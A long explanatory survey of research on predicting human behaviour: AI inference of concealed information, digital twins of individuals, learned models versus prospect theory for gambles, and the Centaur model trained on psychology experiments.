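People sometimes hide what they think. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has studied this with a guessing game in which a person either hid a personal fact or gave it honestly. The study used 5,060 conversations and compared 35 models with humans. Including both conditions helps distinguish guessers that can see through concealment from those that can only follow an honest conversation. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) brings together dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants, and lists inference among the abilities its team has demonstrated in AI models.

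In an earlier talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) called AI systems "superhuman" at extracting secret information. The evidence came from games with 16,000 people, who had an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI. A model could succeed in such a game by passing for a human or by asking a disarming question, so the result does not separately measure how well models infer what people leave unsaid.

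*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) more clearly separates the skill of finding out what a person wants from the skill of using that information. In one experiment, OpenAI's model o3 and 124 human participants each tried to persuade another party. o3 did better than the humans when the players were told the other party's mental state, but worse when they had to discover it themselves. This shows that a model can be good at using information about a person's wants and still be poor at finding it out. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the human advantage may not have lasted.

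There is also some evidence that language models can detect concealed feelings. *Lie detection and language models* (Philosophy bear, 2026), a post on a personal blog, analysed a public set of statements by 80 people. Each speaker described someone they liked and someone they disliked, once truthfully and once pretending to feel the opposite. With enough information, a language model identified the real feeling with up to 94% accuracy. However, this is a single analysis of people who lied because researchers told them to. MoveTheNeedle.news mentions a review of 44 studies of language and deception that found small effects, which varied with the setting. Language models may detect far more than the older methods did, but a test on customers or job applicants with real reasons to lie would be more convincing.

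### Simulating a named person

A digital twin, in this field, is a language model that answers questions as one particular person would. The developer usually puts information about the person into the prompt and tells the model to imitate them. In the largest interview study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, starting with their life stories. The participants also completed surveys and experiments, then repeated them two weeks later. The table shows how often different methods predicted a participant's exact answer on the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. The simulation results are from the paper's 2026 revision, which used Claude Opus 5.5.

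| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting people's answers from their age, gender, race and politics was barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interviews and surveys helped a great deal. The researchers withheld each person's answers to the questions they were testing, and excluded from the test 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

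Earlier reports of this study often gave a more flattering number. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) quotes scores of 0.83 for interviews and 0.86 for interviews plus surveys, calculated by dividing the simulation's accuracy by the person's consistency with themselves. The new result would be 0.92 by that method, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 0.75. It is more informative to say that the best simulation closes about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of giving the most common answer and the person's own consistency.

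The content of the interviews mattered more than their style. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which removed the speaker's style, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. With a random fifth of each transcript, accuracy was 67.1%. Participants directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten during the interview, and what they said gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

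The interviews did not help to predict what people did with money. In five economic games with real payments, participants made choices such as how much of a sum to give to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average prediction error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, while participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when something is at stake. That would fit the worry about self-presentation. But the simulated choices were also more selfish and rational than people's real ones, so the errors may come from how the model represents human behaviour as much as from what people said about themselves.

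Records of behaviour might fill this gap. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which people agreed to let software record their everyday computer use. A model given these records predicted their later behaviour accurately, and its confidence was calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence came true about 70% of the time.

Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

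### Average answers and individual answers

A harder test produced much weaker results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from luxury goods to political news, and gave the twins the same questions. Accuracy in the table is 100% minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a percentage of the scale. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also did.

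| Basis of the answer | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Language model, nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Language model, 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Language model, over 500 earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 points better than random answers, which score 63%. The 500 answers made the twins barely more accurate than demographics alone did, though they improved the correlation. Correlation can improve without accuracy because twins can put people in the right order and still miss their answers. For example, if two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7, twins that answer 3 and 5 have the order right, but each is off by one point, just as they would be if both answered 3.

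The twins were also less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes. The twins' answers matched people's less well on questions where one answer sounds more virtuous, and the twins seemed to favour that answer. Building the twins on Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, made the results worse.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out what the twins were missing. Suppose people rate organic coffee at 60 out of 100 on average, and one customer rates it at 85. Of the extra 25 points, 5 might come from a habit of giving high ratings to everything, 15 from liking organic coffee in particular, and 5 from her mood that day. Researchers can separate these parts if many people answer the same questions twice. In a dataset of about 2,000 people who did so, the general habit accounted for 6% of the variation around the average answer, lasting differences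 on particular questions for 55%, and chance for 39%.

The lasting differences between people on particular questions are the closest thing in such data to personal preferences. The language model recovered only about a tenth of these differences, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues studied, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the twins. This comparison is demanding because it requires other people's answers to the same question, which a company asking something new won't have. Still, it shows how a twin can score well while capturing little about the individual. Of 52 published studies that used simulated people, 35 checked only whether the averages were right.

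Park's and Peng's results may differ partly because of how closely the information in the prompt relates to the question. Many of the survey questions in Park's study concerned things people had already talked about for two hours or answered similar questions about. Peng's studies used new materials on subjects that the earlier questions often hadn't covered. Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern within one dataset. On questions about support for government policies, the model's estimates of individual preferences explained 13.4% of the variation around the average answer. On the other questions they explained 0.4%, although people's individual preferences were about as stable there. A grocer's records may therefore be much more useful for predicting which coffee a customer will want next than for predicting how she would vote.

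Better models and more training have so far helped only partly. Peng and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. Park and colleagues raised accuracy on the General Social Survey to 75.2% by training a model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. But Ahn and colleagues found that two models became worse at capturing individual preferences after training on human answers, even though in one case the spread of answers became much more realistic.

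### Predicting groups

Predicting how a whole town will react to a bus fare doesn't require knowing which residents will object. Shuffling the residents' digital twins, so that each stood in for the wrong person, wouldn't change the town's predicted average. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) uses this to simulate groups without interviews or individual records. Its system predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. On held-out questions from surveys it had seen in training, about 4.5% of the predicted answers would have had to move to another option to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% when the national figures were used for every group. On entirely new questions, however, Claude Opus 5.5 with a few examples in the prompt was more accurate than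 the specialised system.

Group predictions can also fail badly. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer differed significantly from the human average on 105 of 164 measures. The researchers calculated that the twins estimated the average about as well as a survey of ten people would. Good information about individuals reduces such errors but doesn't remove them. The simulations in Park's study that used interviews and surveys varied less than real people did and overstated how strongly people's attitudes were correlated with one another.

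These errors matter to anyone who wants to use simulated people to choose an intervention. Park and colleagues ran five psychology experiments on both the participants and their simulations. The simulations largely got the ranking of the effects right, with a correlation of 0.92, but typically made the effects about five times too large. If that held for advertising, a grocer could use simulated customers to pick the better of two messages but would overestimate how much it would increase sales. Five experiments are too few to be confident of either result.

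Companies already make much stronger claims about their products. In November 2026 the New York startup millionways launched Thorsten-4, which builds psychological profiles from interviews, emails and calls. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the company claims 90% accuracy in predicting behaviour and says it checked the profiles against psychological tests and what people later did. The 90% is hard to interpret without knowing which behaviour the model predicted and how often a guess based on the average person would have been right. The company also cites a 37% return for a trading strategy, but that figure comes from a test that excluded trading costs, and the company disclosed no return from real trades.

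## Learned models against theories of choice under risk

Gambles are well suited to testing predictions of behaviour because prizes and probabilities describe them completely. Economists and psychologists have written formulas for decades to describe how people choose between gambles. Since 2015, researchers have tested those formulas against learned models of behaviour in open competitions and on much larger datasets.

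### One ticket and two theories

Suppose the online grocer gives a customer a raffle ticket with a 10% chance of winning €100. The ticket pays €10 on average. Expected utility theory weights each prize's utility by its probability. If the utility of a prize is the prize to the power of 0.8, each extra euro matters a little less than the one before, and the ticket has an expected utility of

$$0.1 \times 100^{0.8} \approx 4.0$$

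A sure €5.60 has the same utility, so she should be willing to swap the ticket for anything above that. Economists call the €5.60 the ticket's certainty equivalent.

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, allows people to distort probabilities as well. For a gamble with two prizes, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, write the later version, cumulative prospect theory, as

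$$V = w(p)\,v(z_1) + (1 - w(p))\,v(z_2), \qquad w(p) = \frac{\delta p^\gamma}{\delta p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma}$$

where *v* is the utility of a prize and *w* is the weight a person gives to a probability. If δ is 1 and γ is 0.5, a 10% chance gets a weight of 25% and a 90% chance gets a weight of 75%. The table shows certainty equivalents under both theories, with the same utilities as before.

| Chance of winning €100 | Average payout | Expected utility | Cumulative prospect theory |
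|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €10 | €5.60 | €17.70 |
| 90% | €90 | €87.70 | €69.80 |

Under prospect theory, the same customer pays too much for a ticket that is unlikely to win and accepts too little for one that is almost certain to win. Changing the exponent in expected utility theory can't produce both effects. If the exponent is set so that the first ticket is worth €17.70, the second is worth about €92.

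In prospect theory, a loss also counts for more than a gain of the same size (loss aversion). The theory uses this to explain why most people would rather have nothing than an even chance of winning or losing $100, although both options average zero.

### The competitions of 2015 and 2018

In the two Choice Prediction Competitions, entrants predicted what share of people would choose each of two gambles. Participants chose 25 times per pair, and after the first five choices they saw what both gambles had paid. For some pairs, the organisers hid the probabilities of one gamble. In 2015, entrants could study the results for 90 pairs before predicting 60 others. In 2018, they could study 210 pairs and again predicted 60.

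*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) compared methods on the held-out pairs from both competitions. The table shows the results converted to root mean squared errors, which are roughly the typical gap, in percentage points, between the predicted and actual share of people choosing a gamble. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts gambles by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the top prize exceeds €50.

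| Method | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network given only the gambles | 27.2 | – |
| Random forest given only the gambles | 24.8 | – |
| BEAST, a psychological model | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| Random forest given features based on BEAST | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| Competition winner | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| Neural network first trained to imitate BEAST | 7.3 | 6.9 |

Psychological models easily won the 2015 competition. According to *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (2016), variants of BEAST took the first 13 places among 25 entries. The organisers had published BEAST in advance as a baseline, and 14 entrants built on it, which partly explains the ranking. But the off-the-shelf algorithms in the table did much worse. Ho and Griffiths attribute this to the small amount of data, since a flexible algorithm had only 90 examples from which to learn how the 11 numbers describing each pair interact.

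BEAST stands for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. As *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) describes it, a person values each option by adding its estimated average payout to the average of a few imagined outcomes, plus some random noise. Suppose the raffle ticket costs €8 and the customer imagines three draws. There is a 73% chance that all three lose. Leaving out the noise, buying then scores

$$(10 - 8) + (0 - 8) = -6$$

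and she keeps her money. Under the version of prospect theory in the first table, the ticket is worth €17.70 to her and she should buy it. But BEAST also allows for biased imagination. For example, people may treat all outcomes as equally likely. Three losing draws then come up only 13% of the time, so she would usually buy the ticket.

The 2018 competition showed that machine learning could benefit from this theory. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports that 19 of the 20 entries used some behavioural theory, and that the one that didn't came 16th. The winner used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Its inputs included BEAST's prediction for each pair and separate features for the tendencies that BEAST combines, such as avoiding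 regret. Removing either kind of input made the predictions worse.

Plonsky and colleagues also expressed each model's accuracy as the number of people whose choices one would have to observe to predict the next person equally well. This number was about 24 for the winner, 23 for the best purely psychological model and 15 for the entry without any theory. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, and the winner's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with BEAST's. The competition is therefore much better evidence for using theory than for adding machine learning to it. The winner applied a generic algorithm to inputs that came from psychology, although Ho and Griffiths summarise the result as a win for fairly generic machine learning over psychological theories.

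Prospect theory did poorly in these contests, and no model based on it reached the top ten in 2015. After the 2018 competition, Plonsky and colleagues compared the theories on 48 held-out pairs with known probabilities and no feedback, the conditions for which prospect theory was designed. BEAST's error was 10.0 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for cumulative prospect theory with random noise. BEAST's parameters came from a larger set of choices, which may have helped it, but that set included choices with feedback and hidden probabilities, which could also have made it less accurate on these pairs.

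### Replacing theory with data

Bourgin and colleagues first trained the neural network in the last row of the competition table to reproduce BEAST's predictions of how people would choose between gambles. For this they generated about 100,000 new pairs of gambles for the 2015 task and 85,000 for the 2018 task. They then adjusted the network using the real choices from the competition. The finished network needs only a description of the two gambles as input, but its training began with BEAST's assumptions about people.

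These results came after the competitions, when the answers were public, and the test had only 60 pairs. Bourgin and colleagues showed that BEAST's measured accuracy varied widely even between samples of 210 pairs. They therefore collected 242,879 judgements on 13,006 pairs from online workers, with an average of 16 people per pair.

With 1% of the new training data, or about 100 pairs, which is about as many as the 2015 entrants had, the network that had first imitated BEAST had an error of 12.6 percentage points, compared with 19.7 for a network that started from scratch. With all of the training data, about 10,400 pairs, both networks had an error of 9.7.

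### What prospect theory leaves out

A network can predict choices well without explaining them. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) solved part of this problem by building networks that each had to obey a particular theory of choice. They used 9,831 pairs of gambles from the large dataset and tested each network on about 1,000 held-out pairs.

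The network for expected utility could learn any utility curve, but it had to multiply each utility by the stated probability and add up the results. The network for prospect theory could also learn any curve for weighting probabilities. A third network could combine prizes and probabilities in any way but had to value each gamble separately. The last network took both gambles as input together and had none of these constraints. If removing a constraint improves predictions on held-out data, people's choices probably violate that constraint.

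The learned curves looked much like those that theorists had drawn. Utility rose more slowly as prizes grew, and gains and losses had different curves. The network for prospect theory overweighted low and medium probabilities, but much less than in most earlier studies. The table gives the share of held-out pairs for which each model correctly predicted the gamble most people chose.

| Model | Correct majority choice |
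|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, learned curves | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.8% |

The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. In prospect theory, the raffle ticket is worth €17.70 whether the alternative is a sure €10 or a bet that could lose €50. In the data, how people valued a gamble depended on the other gamble's possible prizes and losses, and much less on its probabilities. *To predict human choice, consider the context* (2021), a commentary on the study, argues that the main problem with popular theories is their assumption that people judge each option in isolation.

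Peterson and colleagues then used this finding to build a simpler model, the mixture of theories in the table. It has two utility curves, only one of which shows loss aversion, and two ways of weighting probabilities, only one of which overweights small chances. A network takes both gambles as input and sets how much the model uses each curve. The model is almost as accurate as the unconstrained network and needs less data. This suggests that loss aversion and the overweighting of small chances are real but appear mainly in certain kinds of choice.

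Some of what the networks learned may be peculiar to online workers. Prospect theory was especially inaccurate for pairs in which every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. Hardly anyone should choose the worse gamble, but online workers chose it more often than laboratory participants did. Other researchers later trained a network on the laboratory data and found that its error was about 17 percentage points on the online data, compared with 7 on held-out laboratory data. Assuming that some online workers were guessing and others made noisier choices explained more than half of the discrepancy. Peterson and colleagues had replicated their main results with new participants on 1,000 other problems, but a replication can't remove this bias if the new participants guess as often.

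Two recent studies looked for simpler explanations of such data. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) used symbolic regression, a computer search for short formulas that fit the data. On 8,931 pairs of gambles from the online dataset, it rediscovered both expected utility and prospect theory. Its version of prospect theory predicted the majority choice 82.4% of the time, about as often as Peterson's network for that theory. The best formula it found was somewhat longer and compared the advantages of the two gambles, which fits the evidence that context matters. *A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) assumes that people switch between a few simple rules depending on features of the choice, such as its complexity. Its model predicts choices between two lotteries almost as well as a flexible neural network.

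### Measuring completeness

No formula that knows only the prizes and probabilities can predict every answer, because people value the same ticket differently. A theory's prediction error therefore combines what the theory misses with variation that no theory of this kind could predict. The economist Drew Fudenberg and colleagues proposed separating the two by measuring a theory's completeness, the share of the predictable variation that it captures:

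$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

Here *E* is the prediction error, the baseline is a naive rule, and the best model is the most accurate one possible with the same information. Suppose we predict what people would pay for various raffle tickets. Guessing the average payout gives a mean squared error of 100, a theory gives 60, and the best possible model gives 50. The theory removes only 40% of the baseline error, but its completeness is 40 out of 50, or 80%, because even the best possible model removes only 50%.

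Nobody knows the lowest possible error, so researchers estimate it with a flexible learned model and plenty of data. The accuracy figures from Peterson and colleagues allow a rough calculation. If the unconstrained network is the best possible model, expected utility captures 90% of the achievable improvement over a coin toss, prospect theory 93% and the mixture of theories 98%. These percentages are high partly because a coin toss is a weak baseline. They also measure only whether a theory predicts which gamble most people chose, so predicting that 55% will choose a gamble scores as well as predicting the true share of 95%.

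Completeness also depends on the models' inputs. If these included each customer's past choices, the lowest possible error would fall, and a theory that did not use those choices would become less complete.

### New people and new gambles

Even a nearly complete theory may describe only the experiment that produced its data. Andrews and colleagues tested how well models transfer to other experiments. They gathered certainty equivalents for gambles with two possible outcomes from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers. Each group gave between 72 and 8,906 answers.

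Within a single pool, flexible algorithms had a small advantage. Random forests and kernel regression, which predicts from answers to similar gambles, both beat expected utility and cumulative prospect theory in 38 of the 44 pools. On average, cumulative prospect theory's error was 6% higher than a random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% higher.

Andrews and colleagues then fitted each model to one pool and tested it on another. They divided its error on the second pool by the lowest error that any of the models achieved when fitted directly to that pool. A normalised error of 1 means that the model predicted the second pool as well as the best model fitted to it, and 2 means that its error was twice as large.

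| Model | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 |

Both models transferred almost perfectly in the best cases, but the random forest did far worse in the bad ones. If a new pool comes from the same population of experiments, each range has at least an 81% chance of containing the model's error for that pool. The theories and the algorithms differed less when the models learned from three pools instead of one.

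Thirty of the pools came from a study that asked people in different countries about nearly the same gambles. In 29 of those pools, participants valued the same 27 gambles. When Andrews and colleagues used only these 30 pools, the ranges of unnormalised errors were indistinguishable across the models. A change of people harmed the theories and the algorithms about equally. The large gap between them in the full data must therefore come mainly from gambles that were missing from the first pool, rather than from the random forest memorising the peculiarities of the first group of people.

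An example adapted from theirs shows why. Suppose both models learn only that people value an even chance of €100 or nothing at €25. Expected utility theory fits this exactly if utility is the square root of the prize. A decision tree fits it by answering €25 to everything. In another town, people value the same ticket at €35, and both models are wrong by €10. Now the grocer offers a ticket that pays €200 with a probability of 10% and €100 otherwise. Expected utility theory predicts a value of about €108:

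$$\left(0.1\sqrt{200} + 0.9\sqrt{100}\right)^2 \approx 108$$

The tree still predicts €25 for a ticket that pays at least €100. A real random forest is trained on many gambles, but it has the same problem when a new gamble is outside their range.

A grocer who opens in another town with the same offers might therefore do equally well with either kind of model, while one who invents a new kind of offer has more reason to trust the theory. But this test used two standard algorithms with default settings, and neither incorporated any knowledge of psychology.

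A hybrid of theory and machine learning can avoid much of the problem. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) returned to the winning model from 2018, now called BEAST-GB. On two large datasets, BEAST-GB predicted choices more accurately than dozens of behavioural theories and neural networks trained on extensive data. It also generalised well to experimental settings that were new to it. In the 2021 study, BEAST alone predicted less accurately than the unconstrained network once there was enough data, so its assumptions can evidently improve a learned model even where its own predictions are no longer the best.

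### Gambles in words and games against others

Most real offers don't come with exact probabilities. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) studied gambles described in words, for instance as a consistent option without very high rewards or as one for people who enjoy taking risks. The researchers tried several ways of adding BEAST, including having language models extract BEAST-based features from the text. This time, models without behavioural theory predicted better. BEAST starts from payoffs and probabilities, so it may help little when the description leaves them vague.

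Strategic games add another difficulty, because the best choice depends on what someone else will do. Plonsky and colleagues (2019) applied their method to two datasets of games in which players move in turn. They gave a random forest both the prediction of an existing psychological model and the separate tendencies behind it. This hybrid beat the psychological model alone on both datasets, and on one it also beat every entry in the original competition. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a similar combination by Li and Camerer (2022), who used machine learning to measure how noticeable each possible action is, then put that measure into a theory of games.

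In the largest recent study of this kind, published in 2025, researchers collected more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games. Each player saw a table of what both would receive for every combination of choices, then picked an option without knowing the other's choice. A neural network predicted people's choices better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour. The researchers then modified the network to make it interpretable, much as Peterson and colleagues had done for gambles. They found that people's ability to respond to an opponent, and to reason about what the opponent will do, depends heavily on how complex the game is. A theory that assigns each player a fixed level of skill can't represent this, even if that level is correct for one game.

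## Language models trained on psychology experiments

A network trained to predict choices between gambles can't predict how people remember a list of numbers or learn which slot machine pays best. A team led by the cognitive scientist Marcel Binz, at the German research centre Helmholtz Munich, trained a language model called Centaur on many such tasks at once. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur as able to predict behaviour in any experiment written out in words. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the theories psychologists had written for those experiments, and researchers have argued since about what that success means.

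### Training on transcripts

Centaur's dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, including gambles, memory tests and slot-machine games. Binz and colleagues turned each participant's session into a transcript of the instructions, what the person saw, and each choice and its outcome.

They started from Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta that could already predict the next word in ordinary text. They then trained it on the transcripts. To concentrate the training on behaviour, they counted only errors in predicting the participants' responses, not errors in predicting the instructions or outcomes. As with reward models, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual response.

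Adjusting all 70 billion parameters would have been expensive. The researchers left them fixed and added low-rank adapters, which are pairs of small matrices that correct the output of each layer. If *W* is one of a layer's matrices and *x* is its input, the layer now computes

$$y = xW + \alpha\, x L_1 L_2$$

where *L*₁ has only eight columns, *L*₂ has only eight rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. If *W* has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers, but its adapter contains only 128,000. The adapters added 0.15% to the model's parameters, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

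### New people, new stories and new tasks

The table shows the average loss per response in four tests, so lower numbers are better. A model that always gave the actual response a probability of 64% would have a loss of 0.44, and one that always gave it 57% would have a loss of 0.56.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
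| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Altered task | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

To test Centaur on new people, the researchers trained it on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. It beat the cognitive models, which are theories written as formulas for particular tasks, in all but one experiment. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) reports this as 159 out of 160 experiments, which overstates the number of comparisons because some experiments had no cognitive model. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that 38 of 46 tasks in the dataset had one.

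Centaur's advantage on any single response was modest. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation, was 0.18 against the cognitive models and 0.20 against Llama. Researchers usually call 0.2 small. With almost a million test responses, chance can't explain even differences of this size.

The new cover story replaced the spaceships with magic carpets in a game called the two-step task. In the spaceship version, a player picks one of two ships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but occasionally to the other one, and then trades with an alien who may have treasure. If a ship flies to the wrong planet and the player finds treasure there, a player who acts from habit picks the same ship again, while one who plans ahead picks the other ship, because it usually flies to that planet. Centaur was trained on the spaceship version and still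 predicted players' choices well in the magic carpet version.

The altered task had three slot machines. The training data included games with two machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The cognitive model kept its parameters from a two-machine game and did little better than random guessing, which has a loss of 1.10. The new domain was logical reasoning, with questions based on a law school admission test. There was no cognitive model for comparison because nothing in the training data was similar enough to fit one. Centaur clearly beat Llama in five of six further experiments of new kinds, and the difference in the sixth could have been chance.

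*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that this way of testing puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each participant separately, but here each model used the same parameters for everyone, whereas Centaur could adjust to each person based on their earlier choices in the transcript.

### Using prediction errors to improve a theory

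A model that predicts well can show where a theory goes wrong. Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts approved of them. Suppose the products are coffees and the experts are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The first and fourth experts approve of coffee A, while the second, third and fourth approve of coffee B. The original study considered three strategies, which add up the approvals with different weights:

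| Strategy | Weights of the four experts | Coffee A | Coffee B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh by reliability | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Count approvals | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Follow the best expert | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.875 |

The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. One of its explanations was that people count approvals and follow the best expert only to break a tie. Written as a formula, this explanation fitted the choices better than all three original strategies. The researchers then looked at the ten responses where Centaur's predictions beat the new formula's by the most. In all ten, people had chosen the product with fewer approvals, apparently because a more reliable expert liked it. The formula would never favour such a product, such as coffee A.

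So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. If σ is the weight on following the best expert, coffee A's lead is

$$0.25\sigma - (1 - \sigma) = 1.25\sigma - 1$$

Someone with a σ of 0.9 now leans towards coffee A, and someone with a σ of 0.5 leans towards coffee B. The Akaike information criterion, which measures misfit and penalises extra parameters, fell from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5.

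This method, scientific regret minimisation, previously required a large dataset for each experiment to train the reference model. The product experiment had fewer than 100 participants, so the method would not have been possible without Centaur. However, the researchers found the pattern and scored the new formula on the same people, so a test on new participants would be more convincing. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes later work that repeats such refinements until a readable model predicts nearly as well as Centaur.

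### Patterns in past choices

People tend to repeat or alternate their responses, so a model can often guess the next one without knowing the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur beat cognitive models even when it wasn't given the task description. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when it wasn't given the past choices.

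Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran similar tests on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. When they removed the instructions, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the sequence of responses, it beat them on two. They also replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur did not predict "J" every time, which they take as evidence that it doesn't understand instructions. This test seems weak, because the transcripts still showed participants giving other answers, so the best prediction was that they would keep ignoring the order. Centaur also did better with the original transcripts than with any of the altered ones.

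Binz and colleagues had found something similar themselves. In two experiments, one with gambles and one with choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, they made Centaur predict each answer without seeing the person's other answers. Centaur then only matched the cognitive models. Using past answers can still be reasonable, since someone who has refused three risky gambles will probably refuse a fourth, and the refusals are good evidence of what that person wants. The concern is that Centaur might use only past answers.

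Oh and Gobet tested this on 27 experiments with eight smaller models they had trained on Psych-101. They measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained as they removed information.

| What the model could read | Advantage kept |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Placeholders instead of what people saw and the outcomes | −12% |
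| Past choices only | −26% |

The last two conditions also included a minimal list of the possible answers. A negative figure means the model did worse than guessing, by giving high probabilities to the wrong answers. The models therefore relied heavily on what participants had seen and what had happened to them. But they had never encountered placeholders in training, and the unfamiliar text may partly explain why their predictions got worse. The test doesn't show how well a model could predict from past choices alone. Past choices were enough on two of Xie and Zhu's tasks that Oh and Gobet also tested, but not on average.

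Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of the questions. This barely changed the predictions in a task where people picked the odd one out of three objects, since the order carried no information, but changed them considerably in a task where each offer of money depended on the previous answer. A model that merely continued a pattern of responses would be unlikely to show this difference.

### Predicting the next choice and running alone

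A model can predict a person's next choice well from their previous ones and still behave strangely when it has to make every choice itself. Suppose a slot machine on the left pays out 80% of the time and one on the right 20% of the time, and they swap after 50 rounds. A player stays on the left until round 55, then moves to the right for the remaining 45 rounds. Predicting that she will repeat her previous choice is correct for 98 of her last 99 choices. But if the same rule plays by itself, starting on the left, it picks the left machine for all 100 rounds, even though that machine pays out only 20% of the time after round 50.

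When a model predicts a person's next choice, the transcript always contains what the person actually did in earlier rounds, so an error in one round doesn't affect the next. In a free-running simulation, the model's own choices go into the transcript, so its errors can build up, as they do when a program copies a cyclist's turns.

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur both ways. In a game like the one above, it predicted choices better than Llama but adapted less reliably when it played alone, and in some runs it never switched machines. A simple learning formula, not people, generated the choices it had to predict in this game.

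Another test used human data from the horizon task, in which players have either one or six free choices between two slot machines. People try the machine that looks worse more often when they have six choices left, because they can use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's next choices about as well as the cognitive model did, but when it made the choices itself, having six left did not make it try the worse-looking machine more often. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur did worse than the cognitive model at both predicting and simulating people's choices. In the simulations, it made many more errors than people do, such as sticking to an old sorting rule after it had changed.

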